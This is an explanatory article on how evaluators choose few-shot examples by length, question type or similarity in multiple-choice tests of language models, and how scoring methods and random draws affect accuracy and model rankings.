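# Choosing few-shot examples by length and question type in multiple-choice tests of language models, and what the choice does to the score

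## What are few-shot examples in a multiple-choice test, and how can they affect the score?

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and it can continue the text by repeating that step. Developers often use multiple-choice tests to measure these models' knowledge. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known of these tests, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

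Many evaluators put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, before each test question. The examples show the model what kind of text should come next, which matters most for a model trained only to predict text. They can also change the score considerably. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with up to five examples and about 37.7% with none. Guessing gives 25%.

An evaluator can choose the examples at random or choose ones that match the question in type or length. Each method gives the model a different text to continue.

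### A complete prompt

The prompt below has the layout that Hendrycks and colleagues used, with invented questions.

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about science.

Which of these materials conducts electricity best?
A. Glass
B. Copper
C. Rubber
D. Dry wood
Answer: B

What causes day and night on Earth?
A. The Earth's path around the Sun
B. The shadow of the Moon
C. Thick cloud
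D. The Earth's rotation on its axis
Answer: D

Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon in the same room?
A. Metal is always colder than wood
B. Metal draws heat from the hand faster
C. Wood produces heat
D. Metal reflects light
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction. The questions about electricity and about day and night are the examples, so this is a "two-shot" prompt. The spoon question and its four options form the test item. Option B is correct and the other three are distractors. The prompt ends after "Answer:", and the score depends on how the model continues. The two examples come from an example pool, a set of solved questions that benchmark designers normally keep separate from the test items. MMLU's pool has five questions per subject.

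### Three ways to score the answer

The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D directly after "Answer:" and takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Each letter is a single token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text), so the length of an option is not part of the calculation.

**The probability of the option text.** Here the prompt leaves out the list of options, and the examples end in words ("Answer: Copper"). The evaluator appends each option to the prompt in turn and computes how probable the model finds it. For a prompt *x* and an option made up of the tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the score is the sum of the log probabilities:

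$$\ell = \sum_j \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The uncorrected score favours short options because a probability below one has a negative logarithm, so every further token lowers the sum. Suppose, counting each word as a token, that a model gives every word of the distractor "Wood produces heat" a probability of 0.5 and every word of the correct option, "Metal draws heat from the hand faster", a probability of 0.6. The distractor still scores higher, because its three words total −2.08 while the correct option's seven words total −3.58. Dividing each total by the number of words gives −0.69 for the distractor and −0.51 for the correct option, which now has the higher score.

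Evaluators use several such corrections. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared them on 15 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

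| Correction | Score of an option | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ℓ | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| Per token | ℓ ÷ number of tokens | 73.0 | 44.2 |
| Per character | ℓ ÷ number of characters | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| Against the option's own probability | ℓ − log probability of the option after "Answer:" alone | 61.2 | 54.1 |

The last correction deals with unusual wording more than with length. A model may assign a low probability to "whirlpool bath" after any question, and the subtraction corrects for this. The spread in the table, 17 points on one test and 21 on the other, is far larger than the six points that GPT-3 gained from its examples on MMLU. Comparisons of ways to select examples therefore have to use the same scoring method throughout.

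Researchers also disagree about how to correct for answer length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the scores in a widely used testing program, which reports uncorrected accuracy as "acc" and accuracy corrected per byte (in English, nearly the same as per character) as "acc_norm". The program omits the per-token correction because two models that split text into different tokens would get different scores even if they assigned the same probabilities. Gu and colleagues are not persuaded, because the scores only have to rank the options within one question for one model. They also point out that the per-character correction shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" merely because "yes" has one more letter.

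Correcting for length does not reliably remove its effect. On HellaSwag, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) still found a visible correlation between an option's length and its score after correcting per byte. In Italian tests whose options differed only slightly in length, *Evalita-LLM* (2025) reports that the correction unexpectedly lowered accuracy for most models. In models that take images as well as text, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that dividing by length helped when the correct option was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one, with little or no average gain. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, which implies that dividing by length should help long options. These models already favoured long options before the correction.

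Some evaluators list the options in the prompt but still score each option's full text. Gu and colleagues note that an option's length then matters much less, because once its first few words have identified it, the remaining words have probabilities close to one.

The better scoring method depends on how capable the model is. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the small model Pythia-1B scored 24.1% by letter, no better than guessing, and 31.4% by corrected option text. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text. Gu and colleagues run both methods and keep the higher score.

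The evaluator can let the model write freely, often with its reasoning first, and then **match the written answer to an option**. Either a search for fixed patterns such as "Answer: C" or a second language model can do the matching. This may be the only way to score closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, scores option text for models with downloadable weights but uses written answers for closed models because their probabilities are not accessible.

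The methods can give different results for the same item. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with a question about deserts. The letter probabilities gave A, the pattern search found no answer, and both a model built for extracting answers and the human readers found the correct answer, C.

### Three selection rules and four lengths

Suppose the pool for the spoon question holds five solved questions, each with four options.

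| Solved question | Correct option | Subject and task | Words in question | Words in correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these materials conducts electricity best? | Copper | Physics, recall | 7 | 1 |
| What causes day and night on Earth? | The Earth's rotation on its axis | Astronomy, explanation | 7 | 6 |
| Why does sweating cool the body? | Evaporation removes heat | Physics, explanation | 6 | 3 |
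| In which year did the first crew land on the Moon during the Apollo programme? | 1969 | History, recall | 15 | 1 |
| What is the main job of a plant's roots? | To take in water and dissolved minerals | Biology, recall | 9 | 7 |

The spoon question itself asks for an explanation in physics. It has 15 words, and its correct option has seven.

*Random selection* draws the examples without regard to the test item. Each of the ten possible pairs is equally likely, and the prompt shown earlier contains one of them. The score may change depending on which pair is drawn.

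*Type matching* means choosing examples that share the test item's subject, format or kind of reasoning. In this pool, matching by subject gives the questions on electricity and sweating, while matching by kind of reasoning gives those on sweating and on day and night. Matching by format excludes nothing, since every question has four options.

*Length matching* takes examples about as long as the test item, and the result depends on what the evaluator measures. By length of question, the Moon landing comes first and plant roots second. By length of correct option, the picks are plant roots and day and night. "Length" can in fact mean four things:

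- The length of the question, including any passage or case history that comes with it.
- The length of the options, as a total or an average. The differences among them matter too, because a correct option that stands out by its length can give itself away.
- The length of the correct option alone. To match on this, the evaluator has to consult the answer key for the test item, and so may carry information about the answer into the prompt.
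- The length of the whole prompt: instruction, examples and test item together. This grows with every example, and it grows faster when the examples are long.

Choosing examples with long questions also makes the whole prompt longer, even if the evaluator meant to change only the length of the questions.

Evaluators also decide whether to use the same examples, a *fixed set*, for every test item. Gu and colleagues chose five examples by hand for each benchmark, skipping ambiguous questions, varying the topics and balancing the answer letters. *MERA*, a Russian benchmark (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024), also fixes the examples for each task so that others can reproduce the results. *Per-item selection* chooses examples separately for each test item. These examples can match the item more closely, but other evaluators can repeat the test only if they have the selection rule, the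 pool of examples and any random seed.

An evaluator can draw random examples once for the whole test or once per item. Matching examples by length practically requires choosing them separately for each item, unless all the items are about equally long. MMLU has one fixed set of examples per subject, so an evaluator who follows its standard procedure is already matching examples by subject, perhaps without thinking of it as a selection rule. An experiment that compares "type matching" with "the standard prompt" on MMLU would therefore be comparing two kinds of type matching.

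### How examples change a score

The most common effect of few-shot examples is to show the model the answer format. When a model has to produce the words of an option, some of its probability goes to other wordings of the same idea, such as "bathtub" instead of "whirlpool bath". In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured how much probability goes to the given options. Listing the options in the prompt and adding even one example raised this probability sharply. For instruction-trained models given two examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of the predictions on each of three benchmarks. But accuracy did not always improve, and for some base models, listing the options made it substantially worse.

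Examples can also make a written answer easier to extract. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models of up to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a corrected subset of MMLU. When a pattern search extracted the answers, five randomly drawn examples raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 60.3%. When a second model extracted them, accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 60.7%. The pattern search failed to find an answer in 5.5% of the responses without examples and 0.8% of those with them. More than half of the gain measured by pattern search therefore seems to come from answers being easier to extract.

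Few-shot examples can also distort the score if their answers form a pattern. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test from random words, with four options per question and the correct answer assigned by chance, so a model with no pattern to exploit should score about 25%. They then put the correct option in the same position in the five examples and in the test item. Some models scored above 95%, a few of them referring openly to the examples' answers in their reasoning, and no model averaged below 40%. The researchers created this pattern deliberately, and examples with mixed answer letters would not form such a perfect one, but the result still shows that a model can score very well on questions that have no content.

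That result is a case of *inflation*, a rise in the score that does not come from the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a patient who remembers the bottom line of an eye chart from their last visit can get a better result even though their eyesight has not improved.

A *confound* is a second factor that changes along with the selection rule, so that nobody can separate its effect from the rule's. Length matching can easily introduce one. MMLU's professional medicine questions include long case histories, so an evaluator who looks for long examples in a pool of all subjects may well collect medical ones and match the subject unintentionally. If the score then changes, the evaluator can't tell whether length or subject caused it.

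### Where evaluators still use few-shot examples in 2026

The choice of examples matters most for base models, because they are still normally tested with few-shot prompts. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared test set-ups on 26 base models of two billion parameters in four European languages. They judged each set-up by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently, rather than by how high the scores were. Five examples beat none in 70% of paired comparisons, and in 84% when the criterion was a steady rise. Results from three larger models, of seven to nine billion parameters, also favoured five examples. The percentages pool multiple-choice tests with tasks in which the model generates text.

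Instruction-trained models are tested with few-shot examples on some benchmarks and without them on others, and the choice seems to follow the convention for each benchmark. EvalScope, a testing tool, uses five examples from the development set by default for MMLU. *MobileMoE* (2026), a report on small models for phones, tests 13 instruction-trained models with five examples on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, and with none on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-written science questions. If a benchmark has no separate pool of examples, using test questions as examples leaves fewer to score. *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026) uses the first five GPQA Diamond questions as examples and scores models on the other 193.

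Reports on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, give more detail about the thinking than about the few-shot examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tests its model in thinking mode on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and the settings it lists are the sampling temperature and a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares several levels of reasoning effort, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has separate tables for thinking and non-thinking variants.

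Some evidence favours leaving examples out for reasoning models, though it comes from reasoning tasks in general rather than multiple-choice tests. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples from the dataset significantly lowered reasoning models' scores, and recommends testing without them. On puzzles set in worlds with altered rules, *Absurd World* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, when the prompt included examples. Choosing the examples more carefully may not help much either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tried several methods of selecting eight examples and found that strong models mostly did no better with them than with none. The examples mainly helped to set the format of the answer.

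## How much does the score change when the examples are drawn at random?

A gain from matching the examples to the test item means little unless it is larger than the score difference between random draws. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model by the Russian company Yandex, warns that scores on tests with written answers can be sensitive to the examples.

Estimates of the spread in scores range from under one point to 18 points. Much of the disagreement comes from how many items researchers test and whether they change the examples from one item to the next.

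### Redrawing and reordering the examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy on MMLU varies with the selection and order of examples. They drew ten sets of eight examples, put each set into ten orders, and scored 15 models on 500 test items with every combination. When they changed the order within a set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 points, averaged over the sets. When they held the order fixed and changed the set, it was 2.1 points.

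Gemma-3 27B raises these averages. Its standard deviation between sets was 9.3 points, while those of the other 14 models were between 0.9 and 2.5. GPT-5 nano, the only closed model, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points for both order and selection.

Some of this spread would appear even if all the sets were equally good. Suppose one item in five is a toss-up, which the model gets right after half of the example sets and wrong after the rest. In a test of 500 items, the 100 toss-ups alone would produce a standard deviation of one point. Subtracting their variance from the total variance would reduce a measured standard deviation of 2.1 points to about 1.8 for real differences between sets, and GPT-5 nano's 1.1 to less than half a point.

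Reported differences are larger on shorter tests. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times each with different examples, on 500 items from MMLU-Pro and 100 each from HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of filling a gap in a sentence. The best and worst runs differed by up to 12 points. The gap between the best and worst of eight runs is typically almost three times their standard deviation, so 12 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about four. The difference between best and worst was statistically significant in every case, but comparing only the two most extreme runs makes a significant result much more likely.

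The score can also move very little. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models understand indirect answers, such as "I have to work" in reply to an invitation. The model had to choose whether the reply meant "yes" or "no". With five examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 79.6%, 78.6% and 78.9% under three random orderings. These are averages over six prompt templates, and scores within a single template differed by up to 3.2 points. More importantly, the researchers drew the examples separately for each of the 600 items, so each average reflects hundreds of draws, whose effects largely cancel. Even repeating identical prompts without examples moved the average by about 0.3 points.

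Researchers disagree about whether the order of the examples matters as much as which examples are chosen. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) argue that earlier studies often attributed variation to order when it had other causes. They studied text classification, not multiple-choice tests, and varied one factor at a time while averaging over many random settings of the others. For the model Flan-T5 on a sentiment test, reordering the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points when the other factors were fixed at one arbitrary setting, but 0.9 points after averaging. The choice of examples mattered for most models and datasets, though less as the number of examples grew. Order mattered mainly on tests with many classes.

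A lucky draw can make a prompting method look much better than it is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested five examples, one at a time, on open-ended questions about videos. The best example raised accuracy by 16.1 points over a prompt with no example, but the average gain was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. The five scores spanned 18 points. A second model judged the answers and was given the same examples, so part of the spread may come from how lenient the examples made the judge.

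Run-to-run noise can also look like an effect of the examples. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether 19 recent models could tell real portraits from generated ones, and redrew the four labelled example pictures five times. About a quarter of the verdicts changed across the draws. The examples had a real effect on the more stable models, but most of the instability in OpenAI's models was noise between runs. An evaluator can only separate the effect of the examples from noise by also repeating the test with the same examples.

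### Why a longer test does not remove the error

Evaluators usually reduce random error by adding test items. This does not work for the error that comes from a fixed set, as a simple model of the score shows. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly after example set *s*, and 0 if it does not:

$$Y_{is} = \mu + a_i + b_s + e_{is}$$

Here *μ* is the model's average accuracy over all possible items and example sets. The item effect *a* is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The example-set effect *b* is how much a set raises or lowers accuracy on all items alike. The remainder *e* covers everything else, such as a set that happens to suit one item, or random variation in the run. The terms *a*, *b* and *e* each average zero, are uncorrelated, and have variances σ²ₐ, σ²_b and σ²ₑ.

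The test score is the average of *Y* over *m* items. With a fixed set, the same *b* enters every term, so averaging leaves it at full size. With independent draws for each item, every term has its own *b*, and these average out like the item effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}{m} + \sigma_b^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{per item}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{m}$$

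Suppose a model has 62.5% accuracy and the example-set effect has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is in the range that Li, Wang and colleagues found. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the three variances add up to 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.2344. The example-set effect contributes 0.015² = 0.000225 of this. With 1,000 items, the variance of the score is 0.000234 + 0.000225 = 0.000459 for a fixed set and 0.000234 for per-item draws. The square roots are the standard errors in the first row of the table.

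| Test items | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, per-item draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 100,000 | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |

The choice of example set accounts for about a thousandth of the variance in a single answer, but almost half of the variance in a score from 1,000 items. Beyond that length, adding items while keeping the same example set hardly makes the score more precise.

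An evaluator can also run the whole test with several fixed sets of examples and average the scores, which divides σ²_b by the number of sets. If one item in five is again a toss-up, five sets reduce the standard error for 1,000 items to about 1.5 points. Drawing examples separately for each item gives the same standard error in a single run, with a fifth as many model calls.

Drawing examples at random needs a large pool. MMLU provides five examples per subject, so an evaluator who wants five from the subject being tested can change only their order.

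Matched examples normally differ from item to item, so the natural baseline is random examples that also do. If the baseline is one fixed random set, the comparison includes that set's 1.5 points of error, no matter how many items the test has.

Other researchers split the variance in similar ways. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates item difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and run-to-run noise, but it treats the prompt variations as specific to each item. Its estimate therefore does not isolate the shift common to all items, which is the part that a fixed set of examples leaves in the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging within one test design only reduces error from things the evaluator samples at random, such as items and prompt variants. The scoring method is a fixed choice, so drawing more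 sets of examples does not reduce the error it causes.

The spread between draws also leaves out the error that comes from the choice of test items, because studies that redraw the examples usually keep the same items. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, three runs with different random seeds had standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. The report warns against using that figure to decide whether two models differ, because the sampling of items causes most of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise separates variance in the data from variance in the model's predictions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance in predictions. Comparing two models on the same items helps with the variance in the data, since both models face the same easy and hard questions.

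### How large is the gain from having examples at all?

On recent multiple-choice tests, adding examples often raises the score by no more than the variation that comes from drawing them at random. PerCoR is a Persian test in which the model picks the right continuation of a sentence from four options. In *PERCOR*, Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma 3 27B scored 76.3% with no examples, 78.5% with one and 78.2% with five. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.0% with no examples and stayed close to that when examples were added.

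If all items shared one set of examples, a lucky draw of that set could explain Gemma's gain of 1.9 points. If scores varied between example sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the table, the gain would be only 1.3 standard deviations. Item sampling is a less likely explanation, because the test split has 10,000 items and the standard error from sampling them is only about 0.4 points.

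*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5 with no examples and with three on predicting which of two research ideas would do better. The examples slightly raised accuracy at low reasoning effort and slightly lowered it at medium and high effort. All items had the same three examples, so these small differences could be due to which examples were chosen.

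Gains can be much larger in text classification, especially for small models. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples often improved Qwen3-8B's results by more than 10%, but lowered them by about 4% on one dataset. Larger models gained less.

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found more erratic results when models sorted 200 news articles into four topics. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, then rose to 0.79 with five. Dwivedi and Soni interpret these curves as distinct patterns of behaviour, but they did not redraw the examples, so each point reflects both the number of examples and the particular ones in the prompt.

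### Drawing new examples for every item

Li, Wu and colleagues turned per-item draws into a general method they call instance-level randomization. For every test item, they randomly draw the examples, task description, prompt format and option labels. They then repeat the whole test with new draws and report the average score.

Their analysis starts from the variance of an average over *n* runs:

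$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\,(V - C) + C$$

*V* is the variance of a single run and *C* is the average covariance between two runs. Runs have a positive covariance when they share something that affects the score, such as the same task description. More runs shrink the first term but not *C*, so if an evaluator redraws only the examples and keeps a task description that happens to raise or lower the score, the average will approach the wrong value. Randomizing more parts of the prompt lowers *C*. Drawing those parts separately for each item lowers *V*, because an unusually helpful or harmful prompt then affects one item instead of the whole test.

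The experiments show changes in the predicted direction. On HellaSwag, the correlation between items within a run fell from 0.46 to 0.12, and the correlation between runs fell from 0.21 to 0.16. The drops on WinoGrande were smaller. The variance of a single item hardly changed, as the analysis predicts.

The size of these correlations is harder to interpret. If every pair of items in a set of 100 had a correlation of 0.46, the scores of single runs would have a standard deviation of about 31 points, far more than the 12-point range between the best and worst runs suggests.

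Li, Wu and colleagues' method reduces computation. It needed about three runs to bring the standard deviation of the averaged score down to two points, while the older practice needed about 6.5. But the older practice varied only one part of the prompt between runs, so some of the reduction comes from varying more parts and not from the per-item draws. The comparison also doesn't show how much redrawing the examples alone would reduce the number of runs.

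### When random draws change the ranking of models

The choice of examples can change how models rank, because models respond differently to the same set. Li, Wu and colleagues compared models' scores across example sets on HellaSwag and WinoGrande and found mostly low correlations between models. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B the correlation was negative, so sets that raised one model's score tended to lower the other's. When the researchers varied the examples, option labels and task descriptions on HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models.

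They also derive the probability that a test puts two models in the wrong order. Let *δ* be the true difference in accuracy, *σ_A* and *σ_B* the standard deviations of the two scores over random prompts, and *ρ* their correlation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\delta|}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

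where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two models truly differ by two points and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5. With uncorrelated scores, the weaker model comes out ahead in about 17% of draws. With a correlation of 0.8 this falls to about 2%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to about 22%. If the true difference is five points, a reversal happens in only about 1% of draws even when the scores are uncorrelated.

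Instance-level randomization lowered the estimated probability of reversal in every setting that Li, Wu and colleagues tested. Ruis and colleagues drew examples separately for each item but gave every model the same examples for the same item, so that no model got an easier set of prompts.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of examples seldom changes the order of models whose scores are far apart. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, replaced the examples in MMLU prompts with trivial questions or with questions from a different subject. Accuracy changed slightly, and the ranking of 11 models did not change drastically. The models' accuracy without examples ranged from 42% to 73%, so a shift of one or two points could only swap models with similar scores. Other changes to the test format, including the scoring method and the symbols for the options,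 moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compared models over 100 prompt variants and found that the differences between models varied more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt. A ranking that stays the same when the examples are redrawn many times may therefore still change when the test covers other subjects.

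## Does matching the type of question raise accuracy?

Matching the examples to the type of question raises accuracy on some multiple-choice tests and lowers it slightly on others. The largest gains come from small or older models and depend on an unusual example pool or a very weak random baseline. The results are also hard to compare because researchers mean different things by "type".

### Subject, format and kind of reasoning

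| What matches | Test item | Matching example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon? | Which of these materials conducts electricity best? |
| Format | Which of these animals is not a mammal? | Which of these numbers is not prime? |
| Kind of answer or reasoning | A car travels 150 km in two hours. What is its average speed? | A machine fills 90 bottles in three minutes. How many does it fill per minute? |

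Format is how the question is put, such as whether it is negated, leaves a gap to fill, or has "All of the above" as an option. An example that needs the same kind of reasoning as the test item can show the model a method. An example from the same subject adds less, since the wording of the test item usually makes the subject obvious.

MMLU's standard prompt already matches examples to test items by subject, because each subject has its own fixed examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also name the subject in the prompt's first line. Some subject names include a level, such as "High School" or "Professional", so the examples roughly match the test items in difficulty too. For a baseline without subject matching, an evaluator would have to draw from the 285 example questions of all 57 subjects. Five random draws would include a question from the test item's own subject about 9% of the time.

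Subject matching seems to contribute little to MMLU scores. When Alzahrani and colleagues used examples from a different subject, accuracy changed only slightly.

Questions from one subject can need very different reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their prompt with three high school mathematics questions. One is to count the numbers from 25 to 100, another is to sum powers of the imaginary unit *i*, and the last is to convert between invented units called daps, yaps and baps. The solution to one is little help with the others. With five examples per subject, an evaluator can't match examples to questions much more closely than by subject.

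### Matching by label

*Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of type matching on TabMWP, a set of school mathematics problems, each with a table of data. GPT-3 answered 1,000 problems with two worked examples in the prompt. The figures below are percentages from three runs.

| How the two examples were chosen | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
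|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.2 | 4.0 |
| Same format (multiple choice or free answer) | 66.2 | 0.6 |
| Same kind of answer (such as whole number or yes/no) | 67.9 | 0.4 |
| Same school grade | 67.9 | 1.9 |
| Most similar text | 68.2 | 0.3 |

All the matching rules beat random selection, but by three points at most. That gain may be due to chance, because the three random runs differed so much that their average has a standard error of more than two points. Matching also may not have been necessary for the gain, since using four random examples instead of two gave 67.7%, and choosing the examples with the wordiest questions gave 68.2%.

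The matched runs also varied much less, which Lu and colleagues count as an advantage of matching. But their random baseline seems to have used the same two examples for a whole run, while the matched examples changed with each test item. Choosing examples separately for each item reduces the variation even when the choice is random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from matching.

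Only a quarter of TabMWP's problems are multiple-choice, and the table combines them with the free-answer problems, which could hide a larger effect of matching by format on the multiple-choice ones. Two randomly chosen examples include at least one free-answer problem 94% of the time, but at least one multiple-choice problem only 44% of the time. Matching by format therefore changes the prompt much more for multiple-choice problems.

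Lu and colleagues report separate multiple-choice results for their own method, which trains a small network to pick examples that lead GPT-3 to correct answers. The method raised multiple-choice accuracy on the full test set from 69.1% to 74.1%. The whole gain came from questions with answers such as "yes" or "no", where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 72.8%. When the correct option was an entry from the table, accuracy stayed at about 76%. This is only indirect evidence for type matching, because the network receives the text of a problem without a type label.

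### Finding similar examples automatically

Most example pools have no type labels, so researchers usually look for examples whose text resembles the test item. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding model gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings *u* and *v* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

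The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the value depend only on their directions. The program computes this value for every question in the pool and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt.

Embedding similarity reflects a question's topic and wording as well as its type. For example, an embedding with just three numbers, for kitchen objects, heat and asking for an explanation, would combine topic with type. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

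| Question | Embedding | Cosine with the test item |
|---|---|---|
| Test item: Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon? | (3, 2, 1) | |
| Which metal are most kitchen spoons made of? | (3, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Why does sweating cool the body? | (0, 2, 1) | 0.60 |

The program would choose the question about what spoons are made of, even though the one about sweating uses more similar reasoning. According to *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025), examples with different wording may also require the same skill, so a set that looks varied can be redundant.

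In one TabMWP problem, similar examples misled GPT-3. The problem asks how many more children than parents played tag at a birthday party, and its table lists four parents and nine children. The most similar examples included a question about children's weights that used a stem-and-leaf plot, a table that splits each number into tens and units. GPT-3 treated the party table as a stem-and-leaf plot too and answered 9 instead of 5.

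Length also affects the comparison. Some methods average the embeddings of all the words in a text, so if a 10-word question follows a 100-word case history, the question contributes only an eleventh of the average and the program mostly compares case histories. The examples it finds are then likely to be long too, so similarity selection can become a form of length matching.

Researchers also differ in what text they compare. *Automated Distractor and Feedback Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via In-context Learning* (2023) describes a program that writes distractors for mathematics questions and embeds all the parts of a question as one string. Two questions can then count as similar because they have similar options, even if they ask for different things.

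An older approach counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. It needs no embedding model, but it misses similarities between questions that use different words.

### Results on multiple-choice tests

The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with similar and random examples in three studies: *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su, Kasai and colleagues, 2022), *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for In-Context Learning* (Shu and Du, 2025).

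| Study | Test and model | Similar | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | HellaSwag, GPT-J, varied pool | 70.7 | 62.5 | +8.2 |
| Su and colleagues | HellaSwag, GPT-J, random pool | 65.2 | 63.2 | +2.0 |
| An and colleagues | QuALITY, Llama 2 7B | 33.9 | 35.6 | −1.7 |
| An and colleagues | QuALITY, Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 47.9 | −1.7 |
| Shu and Du | CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B | 34.2 | 26.7 | +7.5 |
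| Shu and Du | SWAG, Llama 3 8B | 35.4 | 29.6 | +5.8 |

On HellaSwag, the gain from choosing similar examples depended heavily on the example pool. Su and colleagues studied which questions to label when the budget covers only 100. They chose one pool of 100 at random and used a program to choose another, whose questions differed from one another but together represented the whole dataset. Similar examples gained 8.2 points over random ones with the varied pool and 2.0 points with the random pool, probably because more test items have a close match in a varied pool. The pool made little difference when examples were drawn from it at random.

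All HellaSwag items have the same task and format, so the similar examples mainly matched in topic and wording. This makes the result weak evidence for matching by question type itself. The scoring method may also have helped, because Su and colleagues scored the text of each ending, and an example about the same activity can make the words of an ending more probable. This effect would matter less if the model only had to choose a letter.

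On QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, the most similar examples did worst. An and colleagues gave each model two examples and measured similarity by word overlap. With the 7B model, even the least similar examples did better, at 35.9%. They suggest that a model tends to copy the answer from a very similar example, and that this answer is usually wrong for the new question. They did not test this explanation, for instance by counting how often the wrong answers matched those in the examples. A difference of 1.7 points is small enough to come from the random draw. But the order was the same for both models, and similar examples also did worst on Qasper, a test with free-form answers about scientific papers.

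**CommonsenseQA and SWAG.** Shu and Du compared six methods of choosing examples with random selection, using four to 20 examples. On the two multiple-choice tests, every method beat random selection at every number of examples. They conclude that not all the methods consistently beat random selection, but the failures were all on text classification. The table shows their results for a plain similarity method with four examples. Across all the numbers of examples, this method gained 4 to 10 points over random selection.

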